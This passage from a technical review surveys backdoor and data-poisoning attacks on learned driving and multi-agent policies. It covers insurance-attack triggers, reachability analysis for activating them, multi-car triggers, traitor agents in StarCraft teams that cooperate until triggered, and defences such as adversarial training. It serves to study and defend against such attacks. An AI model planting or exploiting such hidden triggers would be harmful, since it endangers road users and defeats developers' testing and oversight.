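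The other version was an "insurance attack". The attacker slows down directly ahead of the automated car, which then accelerates into the back of the attacker's car. In many countries the driver behind is at fault, so the attacker can claim compensation. Once the trigger appears, the gap keeps shrinking, so the trigger stays active until the crash. The attack worked in all 20 simulated runs, each with different starting traffic, while the clean controller braked and avoided the collision. On a two-lane ring, the crash blocked one lane and caused stop-and-go waves in the other.

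Without the trigger, the backdoored controller earned at most 1% less reward than the clean one. On the single-lane ring, the averages were 468.2 and 469.2. But that comparison covered only three 400-second runs (20 minutes of driving), which is too short to show how often the backdoor would go off by accident. The crashes also happened at about the speed of a bicycle. A crash at that speed may be enough for an insurance claim, but it is weak evidence of what would happen on a motorway.

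Wang and colleagues also argue that attacking a more complicated traffic system would not take more poisoned data. To find situations that suit the attack, the attacker has to estimate a few physical quantities, such as drivers' reaction times and the gap at which a driver has to brake hard. These quantities have natural limits, so the number of samples needed depends on the accuracy the attacker wants, not on the size of the road network. However, the proof only covers identifying the trigger situations, and does not show that a larger neural network would learn the backdoor from the same number of samples.

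### Getting the traffic into the right state

A planted trigger is useless if the attacker's car cannot produce it. In *Physical Backdoor Trigger Activation of Autonomous Vehicle using Reachability Analysis*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) calculate which traffic situations allow the car ahead to produce the trigger for an insurance attack. They note that attackers had previously looked for workable manoeuvres by trial and error in a simulator.

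They describe a situation $x$ by three numbers: the automated car's speed, the attacker's speed and the gap between them. The attacker controls only their own car's acceleration $u$, within what the car can do. If $G$ is the set of trigger situations, then the set of useful starting points is

$$R(t) = \{\, x : \text{some permitted choice of } u \text{ takes } x \text{ into } G \text{ in time } t \,\}$$

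which engineers call the backwards reachable set. To find it, they start from the trigger and work back in time.

This requires an equation for how the automated car responds. A learned policy does not supply one, so Li and colleagues fitted an approximate model to recorded simulator data. They replaced the three numbers with ten combinations of them (cubes and products), because a nonlinear system can behave almost linearly when described by more variables. Linear systems are much easier to run backwards, and the same calculation also gives the attacker's best manoeuvre.

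The researchers then picked 1,000 random starting points from the calculated sets and tested the manoeuvres on the real backdoored controller in the simulator. More than 99% of the starting points led to the trigger. When the attacker had ten seconds, they only needed to slow down very gently and then hold a steady speed, which would not look strange.

The 99% figure applies only to starting points that the calculation had already marked as suitable. Li and colleagues do not report how often ordinary traffic passes through such points. Their attacker was also directly ahead of the victim from the start, on a single-lane ring where no other car could cut in. On a motorway, the attacker would have to get into that position and then keep it.

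The same calculation could help a designer, who can do it without knowing what an attacker has planted because the trigger set in this study contains the situations in which a short burst of acceleration would cause a crash. Li and colleagues suggest training controllers to avoid situations that another driver could turn into one of these, which would probably mean keeping longer gaps.

### Spreading the trigger over several movements

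Wang and colleagues' trigger is a certain combination of speeds and distance at one moment. Yu and Liu's is a short sequence of movements, each of them ordinary. The attacker's car has to start in a certain position relative to the victim, then, for example, change lanes, cruise for a moment, and change back while slowing down.

A policy needs some memory to recognise a sequence. Yu and Liu's policy has a memory network similar to the LSTM described earlier, and an attention mechanism that gives more weight to the vehicles that matter most. Both improve ordinary driving. In some training runs, the simulator made a nearby car perform the trigger sequence. As soon as the car finished, the rewards for crashing and for getting close to the car ahead increased. The change was brief, and the false rewards were about the same size as the normal ones, so the poisoned records would not stand out.

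The researchers tested four triggers: two on a simulated highway, one on a two-way road where the car has to overtake, and one at a roundabout. They also planted the same backdoors in simpler networks. The table gives the share of triggers that led to a crash within the period they set.

| Scenario | Memory and attention | Memory only | Attention only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, trigger A | 100% | 39% | 4% |
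| Highway, trigger B | 100% | 33% | 5% |
| Two-way road | 100% | 64% | 0% |
| Roundabout | 98.5% | 79% | 31% |

When the driving network had both memory and attention, the car crashed on average 1.8 to 4.4 seconds after the trigger, and the reward in normal driving changed by no more than 3.1%. This network drove best and was also the easiest to backdoor. A developer could make the attack harder by leaving out the memory, but the car would drive worse. At the roundabout, for example, the policy without a backdoor crashed in 20% of runs with both components and in 38% with attention only.

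That crash rate also makes the roundabout result hard to interpret, because a policy that often crashes anyway will sometimes crash just after a trigger. The backdoored attention-only network crashed after 31% of triggers, but it also crashed in 36% of runs with no attacker, so the 31% is no evidence that the backdoor worked. The results from the other scenarios are more convincing, because in those scenarios the full policy crashed in only 2% to 4% of runs without a trigger.

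On the two-way road, the attacker's car was two places ahead of the victim, and the victim ran into the innocent car between them. Because the attacker's car was not in the collision, an investigator would have little reason to suspect its driver, who had only sped up and slowed down.

### Changing a forecast instead of an action

A backdoor can also be in the component that forecasts where other vehicles will go. In an example from *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues, 2023), the attacker brakes, and the automated car then wrongly forecasts that a third vehicle, which is driving straight ahead, will change lanes. The automated car may then brake or swerve unnecessarily.

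Their attacker can alter part of the training data but has no control over the training itself. The researchers used nuScenes, a public collection of drives recorded in Boston and Singapore, and changed the recorded paths in some of the training examples. They then compared four types of trigger:

| Trigger | How well the model learned it | Drawback for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| A car in a fixed position | Only with 30% of examples poisoned | Any car in that position sets it off |
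| A car braking anywhere nearby | Poorly | Normal forecasts get noticeably worse |
| Two cars moving in step | Well with 10% poisoned | Needs two coordinated cars |
| A car braking in a fixed position | Well with 5% poisoned | The attacker has to get into position |

The fixed position probably worked badly because the clean data contained many cars in that position whose neighbours drove normally. The model was therefore trained on clean and poisoned examples that showed the same situation with different outcomes. A trigger that is rare in clean data avoids this conflict, and drivers are less likely to set it off by accident.

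In a 2024 version of the study, Messaoud and colleagues give more detail on the trigger in which a car brakes in a fixed position. With 5% of training examples poisoned, the trigger raised the average forecasting error from 3.5 to 6.7 metres when the attacker wanted the model to forecast braking, and from 3.5 to 4.6 metres when the attacker wanted a right turn. The attacker had only rough control over the forecasts, which missed the chosen path by more than two metres on average even when every training example contained the braking backdoor.

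The trigger also worked when the attacker's car was behind the vehicle whose path the model was forecasting. A car behind should have little effect on how the vehicle in front drives, so someone investigating a bad forecast might not suspect it.

Messaoud and colleagues measured the backdoor's effect on forecasts but not on driving. The earlier attacks on forecasting models lost some of their effect when the planner updated its plan every half second, and the same might happen here. Messaoud and colleagues also tested only one model. *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (2023), by Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli, describes successful attacks on several forecasting models. Its method automatically searches for triggers and disguises them as realistic driving.

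### Triggers that need several cars

Chen and colleagues returned to policies that control the car directly. Their agents learn by offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed set of recorded drives and no new trial and error. A trigger that needed only one car, such as an overtaking manoeuvre, made the agent fail in every test drive. But then any overtaking car would set it off, and the developer would soon notice. The researchers therefore designed three triggers that need two cars:

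- Two cars pass the victim at the same time, one on each side.
- One car passes on one side while another overtakes.
- One car ahead on the left brakes suddenly while another overtakes.

The victim's response is a sudden left turn or sudden braking.

Scripting two cars metre by metre would take a long time, so Chen and colleagues describe the trigger in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what has to be true and when. The operator $\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}$ means "at some moment between times $a$ and $b$". Two cars passing together becomes

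$$\Phi = \mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}(\text{car 1 is in region } A) \;\wedge\; \mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}(\text{car 2 is in region } B)$$

where $\wedge$ means "and", and $A$ and $B$ are small areas ahead of the victim, one in each neighbouring lane. A simulated driver model drives the two cars, so they move like ordinary traffic. A program then scores the result. The score is positive if the cars satisfied the formula, and it becomes more negative the further they were from doing so. After a failed attempt, the program changes the starting positions and speeds at random and tries again.

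The first poisoned agents had a serious flaw for the attacker, because they also made the sudden turn when only one car passed. One passing car looks much like two in the agent's observations. Chen and colleagues corrected this by adding manoeuvres to the training data that resembled the trigger but did not satisfy its formula, with normal driving as the right answer.

Without this step, manoeuvres that merely resembled the trigger made the agent fail in 78% to 100% of drives. With it, the agent failed in 0% to 13%, which is no worse than its failure rate in ordinary traffic. The real trigger remained about as effective as before. Including near misses therefore helps the attacker by reducing accidental activations, and a tester who tries something close to the trigger will probably find nothing. But near misses that are too similar to the trigger can weaken the attack. When the researchers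 included closer ones, the failure rate for two cars passing together dropped from 100% to 91%.

Chen and colleagues attacked five agents, each trained by a different method, on simulated roads of three difficulty levels. The table shows how often each poisoned agent failed to reach its destination safely, with and without the trigger.

| Training method | Easy roads | Medium roads | Hard roads |
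|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 33% → 90% | 45% → 71% | 35% → 31% |
| BCQ | 0% → 69% | 28% → 83% | 37% → 78% |
| COptiDICE | 0% → 100% | 15% → 100% | 33% → 100% |
| BC-safe | 35% → 92% | 48% → 73% | 36% → 71% |
| CDT | 15% → 73% | 32% → 69% | 34% → 65% |

The backdoor worked in 14 of these 15 cases. The exception was behaviour cloning (copying the recorded driving) on hard roads, where the agent failed about as often without the trigger as with it. BC-safe and CDT are meant to produce safer driving. BC-safe learns only from drives with a low safety cost, but the poisoned drives also had low costs, so they passed this filter. CDT was somewhat harder to attack, and the researchers suspect this is because it chooses its actions partly at random.

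More complicated triggers were less reliable. The trigger with the braking car made the COptiDICE agent fail in 90% of drives on easy roads but only 56% on hard ones. Adding attacking cars also made the attack less effective unless the attacker poisoned more of the data. Simulated fog and rain made little difference.

All of this happened in simulation, and Chen and colleagues knew of no one who had tried such a trigger on a physical car. Even without an attack, many of the agents drove too badly for a public road.

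### How often would ordinary traffic set it off?

Chen and colleagues checked how often their three triggers occur in a sample of American traffic data from 2005 and 2006, which records vehicle movements on two motorways and two city streets. The triggers occurred about 13, 10 and 6.5 times for every 10,000 times one vehicle passed another. The researchers conclude that the triggers are uncommon in daily driving.

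That is true for a single car, but not for a fleet. Suppose a company runs 1,000 cars for two hours a day, and other vehicles pass each car 20 times an hour. In those 40,000 daily passes, ordinary drivers would set off the backdoor 26 to 52 times, depending on the trigger, and the company would notice on the first day. A trigger would have to be nearly 10,000 times rarer than the rarest of the three to occur by accident only once a year in this fleet.

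This estimate is rough. The search used a simple test of vehicle positions, and the poisoned agents might ignore some of the cases it counted. On the other hand, the agents reacted to manoeuvres the attacker did not intend as triggers. The researchers tried to make one backdoor respond only to cars passing at a particular speed, but it went off at speeds from 25 to 80 mph, even after they added near misses at other speeds.

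The other studies offer less evidence. In Yu and Liu's simulations, some drivers happened to make movements similar to the trigger sequence but didn't set off the backdoor, because they were in the wrong position relative to the victim. This would help an attacker, but the simulations were few and short. Wang and colleagues chose triggers that resemble genuine data so that nobody inspecting the data would spot them, but this resemblance also makes ordinary traffic more likely to produce the trigger.

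An attacker therefore wants a trigger that is extremely rare in traffic, easy for the network to learn and easy for a driver to perform. These aims conflict because extra cars and movements make a trigger rarer but also harder to learn and perform. Accidental activation would harm the attacker's plans, and it could also cause a crash when an innocent driver overtakes.

### An attacker with access to both the training and the road

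The main limit on this threat is that the attacker needs both access to the model's training and a car in the right place. An attacker with only the car has to search for weaknesses that the model already has.

One obstacle for an attacker is the amount of data they must change. Poisoning 5% of the nuScenes training set means changing about 1,600 of its 32,000 examples (each 20-second recording supplies several), and Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of their data. A single dishonest employee would struggle to change that much of a large company's data unnoticed, but a contractor who trains the whole policy could do it much more easily. Attackers may also find ways to poison less data. *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that poisons only the most influential moments in the training data, though its experiments used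 Atari games, not driving.

Someone with this much control over training could make the policy drive badly all the time, but the developer's tests would probably reveal that. A backdoor stays hidden until the attacker uses it. Using a manoeuvre as the trigger also lets the attacker choose the victim and the moment without sending a traceable signal. If every car a manufacturer sells runs the same policy, they all have the backdoor.

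The attacker then has to get into position. The insurance attack requires only one car directly ahead of the victim, but Chen and colleagues' triggers require two drivers to coordinate around a moving car that may change lanes or turn off at any time.

Even then, automatic emergency braking that works separately from the policy could stop the car in the insurance attack, where it accelerates towards the one ahead. It would be much less useful against a sudden left turn, because the danger may be in the next lane and there may be no time to brake.

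## Can one compromised vehicle make a whole learned team fail?

The backdoors described so far were in cars that drive independently. When vehicles learn to drive as a team, an attacker may need to tamper with only one of them, because the others have learned to respond to what it does. If that vehicle misbehaves, the whole group might fail even though the others run clean software.

Researchers have tested this idea mostly in SMAC, a StarCraft benchmark where each learned agent controls one soldier and the team has to beat an opposing force. Evidence from simulated driving is scarce.

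### Why cooperation can spread harm

An automated car on a slip road could slow down two others on the main road without sending a false message. If the front car on the main road has learned to slow down and open a gap when a car on the slip road speeds up, the car on the slip road can speed up and then hang back. The front car is left driving slowly beside an empty gap, and the car behind it has to slow down too.

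In general, vehicle $i$ observes $o_i$ and acts by its policy $\pi_i$. Its next observation depends on what every vehicle does now, including the compromised vehicle $k$:

$$o_i^{\text{next}} = F(o_i, a_k, a_{\text{others}}), \qquad a_i^{\text{next}} = \pi_i(o_i^{\text{next}})$$

A change in $a_k$ alters what vehicle $i$ observes. This can alter vehicle $i$'s next action, which then alters what other vehicles observe. In a conventional platoon, engineers can calculate whether a disturbance grows as it moves down the platoon. They have no comparable formula for a team of neural networks, so they have to test the team.

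Teammates can also absorb a disturbance, for example by moving away from a car that behaves strangely. But agents usually train with cooperative partners, so they get little practice at this. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, suggested that cooperation, which makes a team better than separate agents, also makes the team more vulnerable when one member fails.

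### Early attacks on a single member

Lin and colleagues tested this on a SMAC map where five learned units face five opponents. The team normally won about 99% of games. The attack on one unit had two steps:

1. Reinforcement learning found which actions by that unit would hurt the team most. The other four units' policies stayed fixed.
2. At each moment, the attacker slightly changed what the unit observed until its own policy chose the harmful action.

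The unit observes 96 numbers between −1 and 1, and the changes to them added up to about 8.3 on average. With the best version of the attack, the team lost all 100 games. The second step requires access to the internals of the unit's policy, which an outsider would rarely have.

However, the team lost nearly every game even without an optimised attack. When Lin and colleagues made the unit act at random, the team won only 3.4% of 500 games, so the trained attack could lower the win rate by at most another 3.4 percentage points.

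*Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker that controls one member of a team and tries to mislead the others. The attacker never sees inside the other members' policies. It trains in a simulator, where it can observe the whole game, but has only its own observations during the attack.

The attacker needs a way to measure its influence. A common choice is mutual information, which measures how much the attacker's action $a$ reveals about a teammate's next action $b$:

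$$I(a; b) = H(b) - H(b \mid a)$$

where $H$ is uncertainty. But an attacker can score well on this without influencing anyone. If it matches its own actions to what the teammate was going to do anyway, $a$ predicts $b$ well and $H(b \mid a)$ becomes small. Li and colleagues therefore drop $H(b \mid a)$. On one simulated task, an attacker trained with the term included did worse than one trained without any measure of influence.

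A second learned agent, used only in training, picks the target action for each teammate that would hurt the team most in the long run. The attacker earns extra reward for pushing its teammates towards these targets.

The attack did more damage than four earlier methods in 10 of 12 simulated tasks. On a map where ten soldiers face eleven, the attacker's teammates split into two groups that reached the enemy at different times. They also shot at different targets instead of defeating one enemy at a time as they normally would.

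Li and colleagues then tried the attack on ten small robots that had learned to gather in one place. With the earlier methods, the hostile robot moved away and the other nine gathered as usual. With the new method, it lured one robot away but the other eight still gathered, so the effect on physical machines was real but modest.

### How BLAST hides a traitor in the team

The attackers above act against the team all the time. BLAST, the attack by Fang and colleagues that the first section introduced, adds a backdoor, so the compromised member cooperates until an outsider sets it off. Planting it works like this:

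1. The attacker takes a fully trained team and picks one member to retrain. The other members' policies do not change.
2. In a small share of the training games, an enemy unit near that member performs the trigger, a short sequence of movements.
3. For a limited time after each trigger, the attacker gives the member an altered reward. The rest of the time, the member earns the team's normal reward, so it still learns to play well.
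4. The retrained member rejoins the team. From then on, anyone who controls an enemy unit can perform the movements and set off the backdoor.

The member's policy has memory, so it can recognise the sequence. It misbehaves after the trigger has finished, which makes the backdoor harder to detect.

The altered reward has two aims. The first is to steer the teammates towards observations linked to failure. To find these, the attacker records many games, looks for the moment when the team's reward was lowest, and saves what each member observed next. The backdoored member $k$ then earns

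$$r_{\text{fail}} = -\sum_{i \neq k} \lVert \hat{o}_i - o_i^{\text{fail}} \rVert$$

where $\hat{o}_i$ is what teammate $i$ observes after the member's action and $o_i^{\text{fail}}$ is the saved observation. The reward is highest when every teammate's situation looks like the one in which the team did worst.

The other aim is to make the teammates act differently than they usually would. The attacker runs the simulator twice from the same moment, with the member acting normally in one run and maliciously in the other. The member earns a point for each teammate whose next action differs between the runs. Because everything else is identical, any difference must come from the member's action. This measures influence directly, but it requires a simulator the attacker can rewind, so it can't be done in real traffic.

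The final reward is a weighted average of the two. An earlier version, described by Yu, Yan and Liu (2024), in *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had the same measure of changed actions but simply reversed the team's reward:

$$r = R_{\max} + R_{\min} - R$$

With a reversed reward, an action that would normally earn the team 9 on a scale of 0 to 10 earns 1. Yu and colleagues tested this version only in SMAC and reported that it reduced the win rate by up to 91.6%. But a reversed reward may teach the compromised member only to play badly itself. The newer version instead rewards it for what happens to its teammates.

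### What happened in the games

Fang and colleagues attacked teams trained by three standard methods. VDN (value-decomposition networks) scores each agent's possible actions and adds the agents' scores to estimate how well the team will do. QMIX uses a neural network to combine the scores instead of adding them. MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) trains a central network that evaluates the whole team's situation, and uses these evaluations to adjust each agent's policy.

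The table gives the share of games each team won.

| Units in the team | Method | Clean team | With backdoor, no trigger | With backdoor, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | VDN | 95.6% | 93.7% | 3.1% |
| 8 | QMIX | 96.8% | 93.5% | 4.6% |
| 8 | MAPPO | 97.5% | 91.6% | 18.4% |
| 3 | VDN | 97.4% | 95.5% | 0% |
| 3 | QMIX | 98.3% | 95.2% | 0% |
| 3 | MAPPO | 97.5% | 94.1% | 13.2% |
| 5 | VDN | 95.1% | 93.6% | 4.3% |
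| 5 | QMIX | 95.9% | 92.8% | 1.9% |
| 5 | MAPPO | 97.9% | 90.8% | 16.7% |

With VDN, the backdoor lowered the team's win rate without the trigger by less than 2 percentage points, so someone who checked only that rate would probably miss it. After the trigger, the team lost nearly every game.

The MAPPO teams resisted better but still lost more than 80% of games after the trigger. The backdoor also lowered their performance in normal play by 3 to 7 percentage points, which would make the backdoor easier to notice.

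It is less clear that MAPPO is safer in general. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared it with QMIX on two SMAC maps where both normally won every game. When the testers disturbed the agents' observations, MAPPO won 66% of games on one map and 31% on the other, against 9% and 0% for QMIX. But when they tampered with the agents' actions, QMIX performed better on the larger map. A traitor's behaviour resembles tampered actions more than disturbed observations, so this comparison only partly supports the BLAST result.

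Recordings of the games show how the teams lost. The backdoored unit left the main fight but stayed where its teammates could see it. Some teammates moved to bad positions, and the enemy killed the units that were still fighting. The team also moved more, attacked less and stopped concentrating its fire.

Fang and colleagues also tried BLAST in a pursuit game, where eight learned agents try to surround ten others that flee. The trigger made the team slower to catch them. In one game they examined closely, the clean agents earned less reward during the attack, and most were slow to recover afterwards because they were in the wrong places. This kind of failure causes delays, much like a badly coordinated merge that holds up traffic without causing a crash.

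### Misled teammates or just a missing one?

A team may fail because a compromised member misleads the others or because that member has stopped helping. A platoon can easily cope with losing a member's help, since vehicles leave platoons all the time, but it would be in danger if one member could make the others drive badly.

Several results suggest that much of the damage in StarCraft comes from the team losing one unit's help. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, random actions by one unit were almost as harmful as the best attack. Under that attack, the unit usually walked away from its team and hid until the team was nearly defeated, and only sometimes lured teammates away.

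Losing even one soldier also puts a team at a disadvantage in the game. Under Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat, a force's strength grows with the square of its size. Seven soldiers against eight then have a strength of 49 against 64 and would lose if both sides were equally skilled. A trained team is more skilled than its opponents, so it might still win.

Fang and colleagues trained the backdoored member with each aim of its altered reward separately, against VDN. Their figures correspond to roughly these win rates after the trigger:

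| What the altered reward encouraged | Team's win rate |
|---|---|
| Changing teammates' next actions | 80% |
| Steering teammates towards failure | 15% |
| Both | 3% |

Changing what teammates do next is therefore not enough to defeat the team. The 80% figure is also some evidence against the missing-teammate explanation, because it means the team could usually win even when one member spent some time working towards a different goal.

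The traitor could pursue the aim that caused most of the damage either by luring teammates into danger or by leaving them to fight without its help, because a teammate's failure observation might show that the teammate is badly hurt or alone.

The robot experiment gives clearer evidence that an attacker can influence its teammates. Nine robots can gather without the tenth, so the robot that followed the attacker must have responded to what the attacker did.

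A team's training also affects how well it copes. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023) describes agents trained to allow for any teammate turning hostile. Under attack, they did about as well as an ideal version that knew which teammates to trust. In one StarCraft game, two weak units retreated while a healthy one moved forward to protect them. Units with ordinary training spread their fire over two enemies. Losing one member's help therefore need not make the team fail, and part of the damage in the other experiments probably came from teammates that had never learned to work without it.

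To separate the explanations, researchers could remove the compromised member from the game, or make it stand still, at the moment of the trigger and compare the win rate with that under BLAST. Any extra losses under BLAST would come from the member's influence on its teammates. Fang and colleagues report no such test, so their results do not show how much of the drop in win rate from 95.6% to 3.1% comes from misled teammates.

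### Less safety at the same score

A compromised agent that makes its team lose is easy to notice, but *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) studied an attack that makes a team less safe while the team still appears to do its job.

The attacked teams were trained by safe multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), which trains agents to earn a reward for the task while keeping a safety cost below a limit. The cost rises when the agents do something dangerous. For vehicles, the reward might depend on getting through a junction quickly, and the cost on how close the vehicles come to colliding.

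The attacker slightly alters what a few agents observe, choosing changes that make the team less safe even if the other agents respond as well as they can. This matters because uncompromised agents often compensate for compromised ones, as a driver does by braking when another car pulls out.

The main experiment used a simulated task in which six agents control parts of two robot hands. The table shows the effect of attacking three of them with the version of the attack that directly targets the safety cost. Each of the four rows is for a different safe training method.

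| Method | Reward, before → after | Safety cost, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 526 → 538 | 66 → 130 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 619 → 627 | 0 → 21 |
| WCMASAC | 633 → 635 | 7 → 26 |
| HASAC-Lag | 543 → 552 | 27 → 47 |

The safety cost rose in every case, but the reward did not fall. The reward can even rise, because the most rewarding behaviour often lies close to the safety limit. A fleet operator who monitored only journey times could miss such an attack or mistake it for an improvement.

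Attacking one agent was enough to raise the cost, but did less harm than attacking three. With WCMASAC, the cost rose by about 6 with one attacked agent, 12 with two and 19 with three.

Zhu and colleagues also proved an upper limit on how much harm the attack can add in a single step. It has the form

$$\text{added cost} \le C\, m^2 \varepsilon$$

where $m$ is the number of attacked agents, $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attacker can make to an observation, and $C$ depends on the system. Attacking three agents instead of one makes this limit nine times as high. The measured cost with WCMASAC only about tripled, so the formula is a worst case and a poor forecast.

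The paper argues that safety rules can help an attacker by making agents more predictable. Its experiments do not establish this, because they compare safe training methods only with one another. The attack requires full knowledge of the agents' policies and the ability to alter their sensor data, so it is much harder than driving badly near a platoon.

### Traitors that wait

A team might try to learn from experience how to stay safe when one of its members is compromised. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) studies the limits of such learning mathematically. A Byzantine member may act in any way while appearing to work normally.

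In this model, a central program plans an action for every member. The Byzantine members see the plan and may secretly do something else. The program can observe only its own plan, the reward and the resulting situation, not which members are Byzantine or what they actually did.

Sun and Wang proved that no learning method can guarantee a secure plan from this information alone, because the traitor may hold back. Suppose a team can use either of two routes, and a traitor could cause a crash on only one of them. If the traitor behaves well on both, the team's records look the same whichever route is dangerous, no matter how many trips they cover. The proof holds even if the team knows which member is the traitor.

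Months of uneventful driving do not show that a group of vehicles can withstand a hostile member. A BLAST-style backdoor, for example, does nothing until someone triggers it.

The second result is more encouraging. After $K$ attempts, the total amount by which the team's plans fall short of the best secure plan is at most about

$$H^2 S \sqrt{AK} + D_K$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in each attempt, $S$ is the number of possible situations and $A$ is the number of joint actions. $D_K$ measures how far the traitor held back from doing its worst. If it always does its worst, $D_K$ is zero and the average shortfall shrinks towards zero, because the total grows only with the square root of $K$. The team can learn to limit the damage without ever finding out who the traitor is.

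The method behind this guarantee is far from usable in vehicles. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of vehicles, so eight vehicles with five possible actions each have $5^8$, or 390,625, joint actions. The method also assumes a planning step that nobody has shown how to carry out efficiently, and it relies on one central planner, whereas real vehicles would each decide for themselves.

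Real developers also have information and tools that the program in the model lacks. They can use physics to predict what happens when a car brakes hard, and they can make a simulated member misbehave on purpose. The impossibility result is therefore a reason to test hostile behaviour directly instead of relying on a good record.

### From StarCraft to the road

Fang and colleagues name connected driving as a possible application of BLAST but did not test it on vehicles, even simulated ones.

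Zhu and colleagues ran the driving experiment closest to this question. In Highway-env, the simple driving simulator described earlier, they altered the observations of one of six learned vehicles crossing a junction without traffic lights. They measured a safety cost, which rose when nearby vehicles came too close to colliding at their current speeds. An attack that chose the vehicle's harmful action based on its teammates' likely responses raised this cost more than simpler versions did. But the experiment compared versions of the attack only with one another, so it does not show how much danger one compromised vehicle adds to normal driving.

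Other driving studies cover parts of the problem. The attackers in the earlier CARLA and highway experiments were outsiders, but Alzubaidi and colleagues simulated an attacker among the cooperating vehicles. Srinivasan and colleagues leave multi-agent training of their adversary to future work. *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (2021) studies the kind of collusion at traffic lights described earlier, where the targets are signals rather than vehicles.

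The StarCraft results are also hard to apply to a platoon because the two differ in important ways.

| | StarCraft team | Platoon |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Move in one of a few directions, attack, or stop | Continuous acceleration and braking, sometimes steering |
| Physics | Units can change direction almost at once | Heavy vehicles need time and distance to change speed |
| Safety layers | None between the policy and the action | Often a separate controller, limits on commands, emergency braking |
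| Team structure | Members move freely and respond to any teammate in view | Members keep their order, and most respond mainly to the vehicle ahead |
| Surroundings | Opponents exploit every mistake | Other road users usually try to avoid a crash |

Nothing checks a StarCraft unit's decision to suddenly abandon the fight. If a backdoored policy in a platoon requested a dangerous acceleration, a separate safety controller might block it, and the vehicles behind would also have their own radar and brakes. However, a car following at 15 metres may crash if it reacts a second late, whereas a StarCraft soldier may lose only a little health.

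As in conventional platoons, a compromised vehicle can affect only the vehicles behind it, unless the platoon uses two-way control.

*Distributed Attack-Resilient Platooning Against False Data Injection* points out that switching off a compromised radio link deprives the vehicles further back of the motion forecast that their controllers use for planning. This is similar to losing a teammate, but much less serious than losing a soldier in the middle of a battle.

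Learned merging resembles the game more than platooning does. In the on-ramp system by Chen and colleagues described in the first section, cars respond to neighbours in any lane, so several might react at once to a backdoored car. However, all the cars in that system run the same policy. If an attacker retrained only one car, as in BLAST, its policy would differ from the others, and the operator could detect this by comparing the cars' software.

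## Which defences work for learned cooperative driving, and what do they cost?

Comparing the cars' software can reveal that someone has replaced one car's driving policy. This does not help if every car has the same weakness, or if the attacker is an outsider who never touches the software. For those cases, researchers have tried training policies against simulated attackers, adding a controller that can overrule the policy, and searching trained policies for backdoors. The evidence comes from simulators, and much of it concerns false observations rather than hostile driving.

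### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training means training a policy against an opponent that searches for its weaknesses. Let $J(\pi,\nu)$ be the reward that policy $\pi$ collects when it meets attacker $\nu$. The ideal policy solves

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\nu}\,J(\pi,\nu)$$

which means that it does as well as possible against whichever attacker is worst for it. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large neural network, so developers approximate it by training the two sides in turn:

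1. Hold the policy fixed and train an attacker against it.
2. Hold the attacker fixed and train the policy to cope with it.
3. Train a new attacker against the improved policy, and repeat.

A developer who stops after the second step has a policy that can cope with one attacker, but that is little evidence of how it would handle a different one.

Sharif and Marijan carried out the first two steps once, using the two victim cars at a T-junction described earlier. They retrained the cars against each of their two attackers separately and measured how often the cars hit other cars, on a scale from 0 to 1.

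| Attacker used for retraining | Collision rates of the two cars before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for leaving the road | 0.55 and 0.40 | 0.08 and 0.07 |
| Rewarded for collisions and for leaving the road | 0.19 and 0.10 | 0.26 and 0.39 |

Retraining worked well against the attacker that kept its distance, but it made the cars collide more often when the aggressive attacker was present. Sharif and Marijan suggest that the cars did not learn to avoid deliberate collisions because they could rarely recover from one. Training against an attacker is therefore useful only if the cars can sometimes beat it.

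The retrained cars left the road less often in both cases, but Sharif and Marijan tested them only with an attacker present, so the effect on ordinary driving is unknown. They also left retraining the attackers to future work.

### The price of preparing for one attacker

Peng and colleagues retrained a StarCraft team against three of their bystander attackers, keeping the attackers' policies fixed, and measured the effect on the team's ordinary performance.

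| | Success before retraining | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Under attack | 0% | 80% |
| Without attack | 95% | 35% |

Retraining raises the overall win rate only if attackers appear in more than about 43% of games. If they appear in a share $p$ of games, the original team wins $0.95(1-p)$ of all games and the retrained team wins $0.35(1-p)+0.80p$. The two are equal at $p \approx 0.43$. Attacks on a real road would be far rarer than that.

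The figures may overstate how much skill the team lost, because its performance was still changing when retraining ended. More training, or more games without attackers, might have recovered some of that skill.

Peng and colleagues also tested PATROL, an existing defence designed for two-player zero-sum games. It tries to balance resisting attacks with doing the task well. In a StarCraft game with one defended unit and one known attacker, the unit won 82% of games under attack and 98% without an attack, so the defence reduced normal performance very little.

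When the researchers then retrained the attackers and changed their number, the win rate under attack fell to 38%. That is still much better than with no defence, where the original attack had cut the win rate on this map by 96%. But the drop shows that a good result against a known attacker can be misleading.

A third defence, CAMP, is designed to counter tampered observations using noise. With it, the StarCraft unit won only 6% of games under attack, which is unsurprising because the bystanders do not tamper with anything. CAMP may have helped a little at the simulated road intersection, where the defended car succeeded in 44% of runs under attack, compared with 28% in the earlier test without a defence.

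### Training the attacker and the team together

Researchers can let the attacker keep learning while the policy trains, instead of preparing the policy for one fixed attacker. Shi, Pei and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging*, with a team of four vehicles on a single-lane road with a slip road.

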